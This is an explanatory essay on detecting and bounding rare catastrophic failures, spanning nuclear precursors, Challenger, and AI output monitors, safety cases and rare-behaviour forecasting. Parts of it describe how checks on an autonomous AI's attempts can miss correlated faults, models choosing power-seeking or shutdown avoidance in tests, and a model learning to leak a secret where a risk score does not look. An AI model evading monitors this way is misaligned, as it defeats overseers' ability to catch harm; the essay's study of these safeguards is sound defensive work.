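The table uses three values of F, taken from earlier examples in which the failure rate doubles. F is 21 if the operator corrects the fault as soon as the alarm fires. With a two-day lag, F is 61 if the fault reaches only 1% of traffic and 4,021 if it reaches all traffic.

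| Catastrophic share (q) | F = 21 | F = 61 | F = 4,021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 19% | 46% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 4% |

If q is 1 in 1,000, an alarm after 21 failures is early enough to avoid a catastrophe 98% of the time, but only if the failures stop at once. If stopping them takes two days in a busy service, a catastrophe is almost certain.

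Ordinary failures can be catastrophic too. The busy service has 1,000 of them a day, so with q at 1 in 1,000 it would suffer about one catastrophe a day even before the failure rate doubled. To keep the annual chance of a catastrophe from ordinary failures at 1%, q would have to be about 1 in 36 million. The 4,021 failures would then carry a 0.01% risk of catastrophe. If nobody noticed the doubling for a year, the annual chance would rise from 1% to 2%. A good alarm would prevent almost all of that rise but would not reduce the original 1%.

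A new fault may also have a much higher q than the ordinary failures, so a long record of harmless failures does not show that the next ones will be harmless. Precursors give useful warning only under certain conditions:

- The lesser failures share a cause with the catastrophe. A chatbot's arithmetic mistakes reveal little about whether it would help someone make a weapon.
- The operator knows q roughly, and q stays stable.
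- Precursors are common enough to count. If half of all failures are catastrophic, an alarm that needs three failures comes too late seven times in eight.
- Someone acts on the precursors before the catastrophe.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the longest-running programme of this kind covered here. It began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme looks for early warnings of damage to a reactor's core.

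Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor reviews 100 to 200 reports a year and screens out about 85%. For the rest, analysts may enter what failed into a computer model of the plant's possible accidents and calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. An event usually counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

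The NRC's analysts estimate q separately for each event, so they don't need a single value for all failures. They also look for faults that overlap. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator failed its monthly test and turned out to have been unusable since the previous test. For five days of that month, a second generator was out for maintenance. Neither outage did any harm, but a loss of grid power during those five days would have been much more dangerous than at other times.

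According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts examined 24 of 165 reports in 2024. Nine of those 24 described precursors, and inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had described in such a report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total calculated risk. A chart that weighted every precursor equally would therefore mostly track events that each contributed little to that risk.

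Such a chart would also be slow. Even with all American plants combined, at 7.4 precursors a year and with a threshold of 4, it would take about 17 months to detect a doubling of the rate. A single site has far too few precursors for a chart. The South Texas Project had only one on record before 2024, from 1993, and then had three in one year.

The calculated risks are more informative than the counts. The two largest precursors each had at least a 1 in 10,000 but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. That puts the total risk from all 74 between about 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000 over the decade. A monitor that counted only damaged cores would have recorded nothing in that time.

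These figures depend on the models, and the decade without core damage is weak evidence for them, because it would have been about 97% likely even if the true risk had been ten times the upper figure. Most of the models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts must assess those risks separately. Plants also do not usually report the failure of one of several parallel systems, so some overlapping faults are hard to find.

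A dangerous fault can also go unnoticed for a long time. At the Shearon Harris plant, a system for injecting cooling water at high pressure was unavailable for an entire refuelling cycle before anyone discovered the fault in 1991. The NRC put the resulting chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

Even a known problem may not be repaired effectively. NRC names ineffective corrective action programmes and inadequate procedures as the two most likely causes of the precursors linked to inspection findings.

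### The O-ring damage before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to excerpts from the official findings in the Los Angeles Times (1986), hot gas leaking through a joint in the right booster rocket caused the break-up. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each such joint.

The loss of Challenger had many precursors. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed the condition of the O-rings flight by flight. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and 14 of those 23 showed signs of heat or escaping gas at an O-ring, including two of the first eight and 12 of the last 15.

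A CUSUM tuned in hindsight to those two rates, with a threshold of 4, would have fired after the flight of 29 April 1985. When engineers took apart one of that flight's joints in June, they found that the main O-ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, nearly twice the predicted maximum of 0.090, and the backup ring had also started to erode.

NASA reacted at about the time the chart would have fired. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint. Under NASA's rules, the constraint applied until engineers resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's. Five days before the accident, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

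The precursors were therefore frequent enough, and the warning came seven months before the accident. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had responded to earlier damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.

They also had reason to doubt that q was stable. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch, while the coldest on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. In 1985 laboratory tests, an O-ring kept contact with the moving metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Flights in warm weather were therefore a poor guide to how often a damaged seal would fail in the cold.

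The flight record also suggested that cold made damage more likely. The joints between the rocket segments, where Challenger's leak occurred, had been damaged on three of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. But the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred at both low and high temperatures, and they couldn't see the pattern without the undamaged flights.

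Both cold and a leak test contributed to O-ring damage. The test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas, and NASA had raised the air pressure it used. In the nozzle joints, problems rose from 12% of flights to 56% after one increase in pressure and to 88% after another. Part of the increase in damage therefore came from the leak test, and a chart of damaged flights could not have separated its effect from the weather's.

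### The dispute over minor injuries

In the 1930s, the workplace safety writer Herbert Heinrich proposed that every major injury comes with 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. If this ratio held everywhere, an operator could calculate q from it. The value of q would be 1 in 330 if near misses count as failures, and 1 in 30 if only injuries do. The chance of a major injury among 21 failures would be 6% by the first definition and 51% by the second.

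Fred Manuele questioned Heinrich's ratio in a 2002 book. He noted that Heinrich had changed it without explanation in later editions of his own book, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Other critics doubt that removing the causes of minor injuries prevents severe ones.

Research on American mines supports a weaker version of Heinrich's idea, one that doesn't require a fixed ratio. Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, discussed one such study in the trade magazine ISHN. The study found that less severe events in a mine help predict a later death there. *Heinrich Revisited* also found that such events can predict deaths in a subsequent year, with significant caveats.

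Minor injuries can predict deaths without causing them or sharing their immediate cause, because a badly run mine may have more of both. But suppose a mine has 330 incidents a year in Heinrich's proportions, and its one major injury comes from falling rock. If better flooring prevents 200 near misses caused by slipping, total incidents fall by 61% but the danger from falling rock stays the same. The share of incidents that cause major injury rises from 1 in 330 to 1 in 130, so a manager who still used the old figure would underestimate the risk per incident by a factor of 2.5.

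An AI developer could make the same mistake by training away a model's most visible small failures without removing their cause. The chart would then show fewer small failures, but the risk would remain.

### Checks before an output takes effect

When a check such as a chatbot's output filter blocks a dangerous event, the operator can learn of the danger without waiting for a lesser failure to do harm.

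Let d be the chance that the check catches a dangerous event, and s the chance that an uncaught event does damage. Each event then ends in one of three ways:

- the check catches it, with probability d
- it gets through and does damage, with probability (1 − d)s
- it gets through and does no damage, with probability (1 − d)(1 − s)

If an event gets through harmlessly and unnoticed, nothing changes and the operator waits for the next one. What matters is whether a catch or damage comes first:

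chance of damage before the first catch = (1 − d)s / (d + (1 − d)s)

If the check catches 90% of dangerous events and half of the others do damage, the chance of damage before the first catch is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. The first catch ends the sequence, so this chance does not keep growing with traffic, unlike the chance of at least one catastrophe in an unchecked service.

The warning comes in time only if the operator stops all the dangerous activity at the first catch. If ten more dangerous events occur before the shutdown, the chance of damage rises from 5% to about 43%. If the service keeps running after every catch, 100 dangerous events make damage about 99% likely.

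The operator also has to tell real catches from false alarms. A busy service cannot shut down for every false alarm, and a real catch may wait for review while further dangerous events get through.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, used this kind of calculation in a proposal for how developers could justify deploying advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. They start from the usual formula for at least one success in many independent tries, but reject it partly because developers can react to failed attempts. They divide the risk from an AI system acting on its own into two parts:

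risk = chance of at least one competent attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one

If the chance of an attempt is 10%, and the chance that an attempt then succeeds before any warning is 5%, the risk is 0.5%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit for a whole deployment. To meet that limit, the check would have to catch about 98% of attempts instead of 90%.

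Developers can estimate the second part by testing the checks in a mock environment, on the cautious assumption that the system uses the best strategy available to it. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the testers can find that strategy. Clymer and colleagues also note that attempts are not independent, since a system may learn from a failed attempt that nobody noticed. They suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

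### When checks miss the same things

The 5% figure assumes that the check has an independent 90% chance of catching each dangerous event. In practice, a check may catch some kinds of danger every time and others never. Suppose that all the dangerous events come from one fault, and that the check detects the results of nine faults in ten. It still catches 90% of events on average across faults. But if the service has the tenth fault, the check misses every event, and the events continue until one does damage.

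| Share of dangerous events caught on average | Independent misses, half do damage | Independent misses, 1 in 100 does damage | The check always misses certain faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1% |

Whether misses are independent matters most when most of them are harmless. If they are independent, the check would almost certainly catch something before the rare damaging event, but if it never recognises the fault, the harmless misses give no warning. At a 90% catch rate, the chance of damage is about 0.1% in the first case and 10% in the second.

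Adding a second check helps only if it catches some events that the first misses. If two independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous events, together they catch 99%, which reduces the chance of damage before the first catch from 5% to 0.5%. If both miss exactly the same events, that chance stays at 5%. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. They suggest using different training data and then testing whether the mistakes differ.

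When one check catches something another missed, the operator gets a harmless warning that both could miss something later. Developers can count such cases during a gradual release and stop expanding the release if they become more common. But correlated failures can be catastrophic without any such warning, as Clymer and colleagues note, because all the checks may work until they fail together. A low count of single failures is therefore reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the checks do not share a weakness.

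### Stopping an answer partway through

The main monitor tested in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* uses a separate model to score the safety of the unfinished answer at each step. The alarm fires the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold, and can stop the answer or send it to a person or a stronger checker.

The researchers use earlier answers with known labels to set the threshold so that the share of safe answers that trigger an alarm stays below a chosen limit, either on average or with high confidence. This guarantee depends on future answers resembling the earlier ones, and it does not limit how many unsafe answers get through.

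The same method can instead limit the share of unsafe answers that the monitor misses, but this causes more false alarms. To guarantee a limit of 1% on average, the formula requires at least 99 unsafe examples, even if the monitor misses none of them. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the operator would have to invent the examples, and real cases may not resemble them.

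When the monitor detected a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, it did so about halfway through the steps on average. More complicated methods detected more wrong answers but took longer. For harmful content, the results depended on the model that supplied the scores. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers on a dataset that model was specially trained for, but less than 80% in a set of conversations where people deliberately tried to get harmful responses.

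A version for mathematics that needed less compute used the answering model's own confidence as the score. With false alarms limited to about 30%, it caught roughly half of the wrong answers, while the version with a separate model caught more than 90%.

Even with a false-alarm limit of 5%, a monitor could wrongly interrupt up to 50 million answers a day in a service that gives a billion safe ones. It could still prevent harm in individual conversations, but the operator could not shut down the service at every alarm.

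The experiments also do not establish whether the alarm comes before the harm is complete. Each answer or conversation has only one label, so the data do not show at which step it became dangerous, and an alarm at the last step still counts as a detection. An alarm halfway through is probably early enough for a mathematics problem, where the user mainly relies on the final result, but the first half of a set of dangerous instructions may already contain what the user needs.

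Late alarms lower the effective value of d. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of dangerous answers and half of those it misses do damage. The chance of damage before the first catch is then 11%. If a quarter of its alarms come too late, the monitor stops only 60% of dangerous answers in time. Even if only half of the answers caught late do damage, the chance of damage before the first timely catch rises to 25%.

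An operator can avoid late alarms by withholding the whole answer until the check has finished, but this makes the service slower. When an action can't be undone, such as sending a payment, the check has to finish before the action starts, because an alarm during the transfer is no more useful than one afterwards.

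## What can be known before the first failure?

If a monitor has never recorded a catastrophe, that is some evidence that the system is safe, because a very dangerous system would probably have caused one already. If each interaction independently has a chance c of causing the event, the chance of no event in n interactions is about e^(−cn). That chance falls to 5% when cn reaches 3. After n interactions without an event, the operator can be 95% confident that c is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

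Suppose a service with a billion interactions a day has run for a year without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on c, the chance of a catastrophe per interaction, is about 1 in 122 billion. If c were at that limit, the next year would bring three catastrophes on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A year without a catastrophe also does little to distinguish between lower values of c, since the chance of such a year is 69% if c is 1 in a trillion and 96% if c is 1 in 10 trillion.

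The rule assumes that the monitor detects every such event. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it detects none, the absence of alarms is no evidence about how often the events occur.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. American drivers cause about one fatality per 100 million miles. A car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, according to a calculation cited in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, that would take more than two and a half years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

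### Even odds after a clean record

The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated instead how long a clean record is likely to continue. They began with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After a clean period of length t₀, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), since high rates would probably have produced a failure. Averaging the chance of surviving a further period t over all these rates gives

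chance of no failure in the next period = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the next period is as long as the clean one, the chance that it will also be clean is 1 in 2. If it is ten times as long, the chance is 1 in 11.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But prior knowledge has to be very strong to change the conclusion. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million hours, an observer must have given it at least about a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test raised the observer's estimate by at most about four percentage points.

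Civil aviation has required such extreme reliability for decades, limiting catastrophic failure conditions to one in a billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

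Finding and fixing faults during the test does not shorten the test enough. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and estimated that the program would need about 17 repairs to become reliable enough. Finding just the last of those faults would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use.

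AI developers can run far more tests than aircraft makers could in 1991, because models are easy to copy and an interaction may take seconds. Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results would notice a failure, since a faulty marker could miss failures even across a billion tests.

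### How much use a clean test allows

The rule of three also limits how long an operator can rely on clean tests to justify running a system. If n tests were clean, c may be as high as 3/n, so m interactions in deployment carry a risk of up to about 3m/n. To keep this risk to 1 in 1,000 or less, m can be at most n/3,000. A billion clean tests therefore allow about 333,000 interactions, which the service with a billion interactions a day handles in 29 seconds. A year of its traffic would require about 1.1 quadrillion clean tests.

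The flat prior gives a looser limit of about a million interactions after a billion tests, because it averages over the plausible rates instead of using a rate near the top of the range. That is still less than a minute and a half of traffic.

An operator can extend the limit in small steps, adding each clean step to the record. This keeps the risk of each step small but doesn't change the total risk over the deployment. Under the flat prior, a step about a thousandth as long as the record so far carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. After 693 such steps, deployment has added as many interactions as the original test contained, and the chance of having had no catastrophe is again one half.

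### Forecasts from probabilities instead of counts

The calculations so far use only whether each test ended in a failure. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because the model chooses its words at random according to probabilities it calculates. When a prompt gets a harmless answer, a tester can sometimes work out that it had a one in a million chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast behaviour that had not yet occurred in testing.

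Their method starts with each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. For a specific harmful text, the tester can calculate this probability directly from the model. For a broader outcome, such as any useful instructions for making a poison, the tester samples many answers to the same query and counts the harmful ones.

Next, the tester ranks the queries by probability and looks at how quickly the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If these points lie close to a straight line, the tester can extend the line to queries rarer than any in the test.

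In the invented example below, the exponent of the highest probability halves with each tenfold increase in queries, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² and so on. These values form a straight line on this scale.

| Number of queries | Typical highest probability of harm from one query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 |

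A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answer. The developer could still use the highest probabilities of harm among those queries to estimate that a million queries are likely to include one that produces a harmful answer about a third of the time it is asked.

The last step combines the measured and forecast probabilities into the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment, which is the relevant figure for a first-occurrence risk. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

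Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used a small part of them to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single query, and compared the forecast with the highest probability among the rest. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 queries, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

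They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, depending on a customer's instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in that case.

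These results are much more informative than a count of zero, but a 10- or 20-fold error is large for a safety limit. A developer who forecasts a risk of 1 in 1,000 could face one of 1 in 50. The tests also covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, while forecasting a year of traffic at a billion queries a day from a million test queries means extrapolating 365,000-fold.

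The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last test query and that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The researchers' own queries for each substance came from one model following one instruction, so they were probably more alike than real users' queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' chatbot prompts that were labeled toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

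Errors like this can arise when the test contains no queries of the most dangerous kind. If one query in 300 uses an unusual trick, a test with 44 queries will probably include none, while a deployment with 900 will include about three. The ordinary queries then contain little or no information about what the trick does. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that in such a case, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the scores of rare ones.

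Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare behaviour follows the forecast line more closely. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version on the toxic prompts reduced it by a factor of 3.2, which roughly halves the typical error. Training against a risk score can make the score less trustworthy, because the model could learn to leak the password later in its answer, in a part the score does not cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer answers from each of several versions of a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. They have not tried the method on models above 8 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

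Other work measures rare behaviour more efficiently but does not solve the problem of unfamiliar queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those answers is very long, then one prompt in 100 produces a very long answer. The method keeps searching near the worst prompts found so far, so it can estimate small probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the estimates changed substantially when the researchers used a different one. They warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

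*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its test was easier. The researchers took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and split them at random, using 30% as the evaluation set to forecast the other 70%, the deployment set. The deployment set was only a little over twice as large, and nearly every request must have appeared in both sets.

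Jones and colleagues suggest that operators could also track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic. A rise in that probability could trigger an alarm before the first harmful answer. For this to work, the operator must be able to define the harmful outcome in advance, and the probability must be large enough to measure. If a query produces harm once in a million answers, 100 samples will almost certainly contain no harmful answers.

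### What earlier confidence can add

Engineers often have reasons to trust a system besides its test record, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof about its code. Bishop and colleagues show how an operator gradually releasing a new system can combine such confidence with a record of no failures to calculate how far to expand its use. They call this "confidence bootstrapping".

The operator first states the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. Without such a fault, the system will never cause that kind of accident. In case there is one, the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the accident rate that is consistent with the record. This worst case is an intermediate rate, because a very high rate would probably have caused an accident already and a very low one would do little harm in the next period.

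The table applies this method to a billion clean interactions and a 1 in 1,000 limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Further interactions allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 million |
| 90% | 26 million |
| 99% | 310 million |
| 99.6% | 1 billion |
| 99.9% | no limit |

An operator with no prior confidence that the system is free of dangerous faults gets no allowance, because the method must then consider accident rates so high that a clean record would have taken extreme luck. An operator who is already 99.9% sure does not need the record. The record helps most between these extremes, but the operator must already be 99.6% sure that the system has no dangerous fault to run it for as long again.

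That level of confidence may be possible for a simple device that stops a factory vehicle when something blocks its path. Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for cars on public roads, whose software relies heavily on machine learning, and a general-purpose chatbot is even harder to check. For such systems, they suggest starting instead from confidence that the accident rate is below some very small value. The method then works for a short time, but a record without accidents can never bring the predicted risk below that value. To lower it further, the developer needs evidence from other sources.

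A growing fleet uses up the allowance faster. Suppose a clean record justifies five times as much further driving. After one clean year, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years. If new vehicles join at a steady rate from the start, the same allowance lasts only about 1.45 years, because the fleet drives more each year.

The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, unless the operator can show that any changes do not make it less safe. After a change, the old record may add little. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle had completed 200 test scenarios without failure in its new setting. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised confidence in its safety only from 84% to about 90%, and more of them would have added hardly anything. AI developers who replace their models every few months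 face this problem with each release.

Aircraft fleets already grow in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) estimates that a new type may make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights in service. The tests alone could not justify confidence in that many flights. Regulators can instead be confident about a small fleet's first six months, then use that record to justify the next six. This approach can fail, as it did with the 737 MAX, which had its first crash while the fleet was still small.

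Early operation carries the most risk because nobody yet knows whether the safety claim is correct. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the example of a system whose makers claim a one in a billion chance of an accident per use. Suppose they are 99% likely to be right, but the chance is 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The average risk of the first use is then

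0.99 × 1 in a billion + 0.01 × 1 in 1,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

Nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change it. Reducing the risk substantially would require better reasons to believe the claim, or a lower accident rate if the claim is wrong.

In this example, the chance that the first accident happens is about 0.63% in the first 1,000 uses, 0.23% in the second thousand and 0.09% in the third. If the claim is wrong, the accident will probably come early, so a long clean record is good evidence that the claim is right. For a first-occurrence risk, the operator gets this evidence after taking most of the risk.

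### Survivors and clean records

If a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it, everyone who looks back will find a clean record, however large the risk was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of human extinction. For example, the chance of surviving 50 years is 61% if the annual risk is 1%, but 0.5% if the annual risk is 10%, so survival seems to favour the lower risk by more than 100 to 1. According to the shadow argument, survival favours neither, because observers see a clean record in both cases. The philosopher Teruji Thomas is among the critics who deny that this bias exists. On their view, a person's own survival counts as evidence in the usual way, because it was not guaranteed and was much more likely if the risk was low. The dispute matters little for most deployed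 systems, because outsiders would survive to report a catastrophe. Ordinary survivorship bias still applies to these systems, because a survey of companies that use a risky system will find too many clean records if the companies ruined by the system no longer exist to answer.

### Limits that do not rely on a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest designing the wider system so that its software does not need to be extremely reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is practical to test, since 30,000 trials without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

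The failure probabilities of separate safety mechanisms can be multiplied together only if the mechanisms fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs. The versions run once a second and take a majority vote. The chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not. For an AI system, checking for independence means testing the safeguard on the dangerous actions that the model would actually attempt.

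Limiting use reduces the number of chances for a catastrophe. If three billion tests without a catastrophe have shown that the chance of one is below 1 in a billion per interaction, a cap of a million interactions keeps the total risk below 1 in 1,000. The operator has to show that the tests resemble the permitted use and that nobody can get around the cap. The cap also has to use the same unit as the tests. An AI agent that takes 1,000 steps to finish one task may have 1,000 chances to do harm, so if each test covered a single step, a cap of a million steps would allow only 1,000 such tasks.

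Limits on damage can turn a first-occurrence risk into one that an alarm can handle. If an AI agent pays bills from an account that never holds more than $1,000, no single payment can lose more than that. The operator has to show that the bank enforces the limit, that the agent cannot open another account or borrow, and that small losses cannot add up too far before someone stops them. If the account refills after each payment, the 21 failures before an alarm could cost up to $21,000, and the 4,021 failures in the busy service with a two-day lag could cost about $4 million. A cap on total daily payments would prevent this, but no such cap exists for harm that comes from information.

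Limits on irreversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. A system can move files to an archive instead of deleting them, or hold a large payment until a person approves it. The operator has to show that its list of irreversible actions is complete, including combinations of steps that are each reversible, and test that staff can restore the files and that the agent cannot reach the archive. The delay must also be longer than the harm takes to appear. A 30-day hold on payments would not stop a fraud that customers report after 60 days. For an action that nobody can undo, even shortly afterwards, the operator needs evidence that the check beforehand works on the first attempt.
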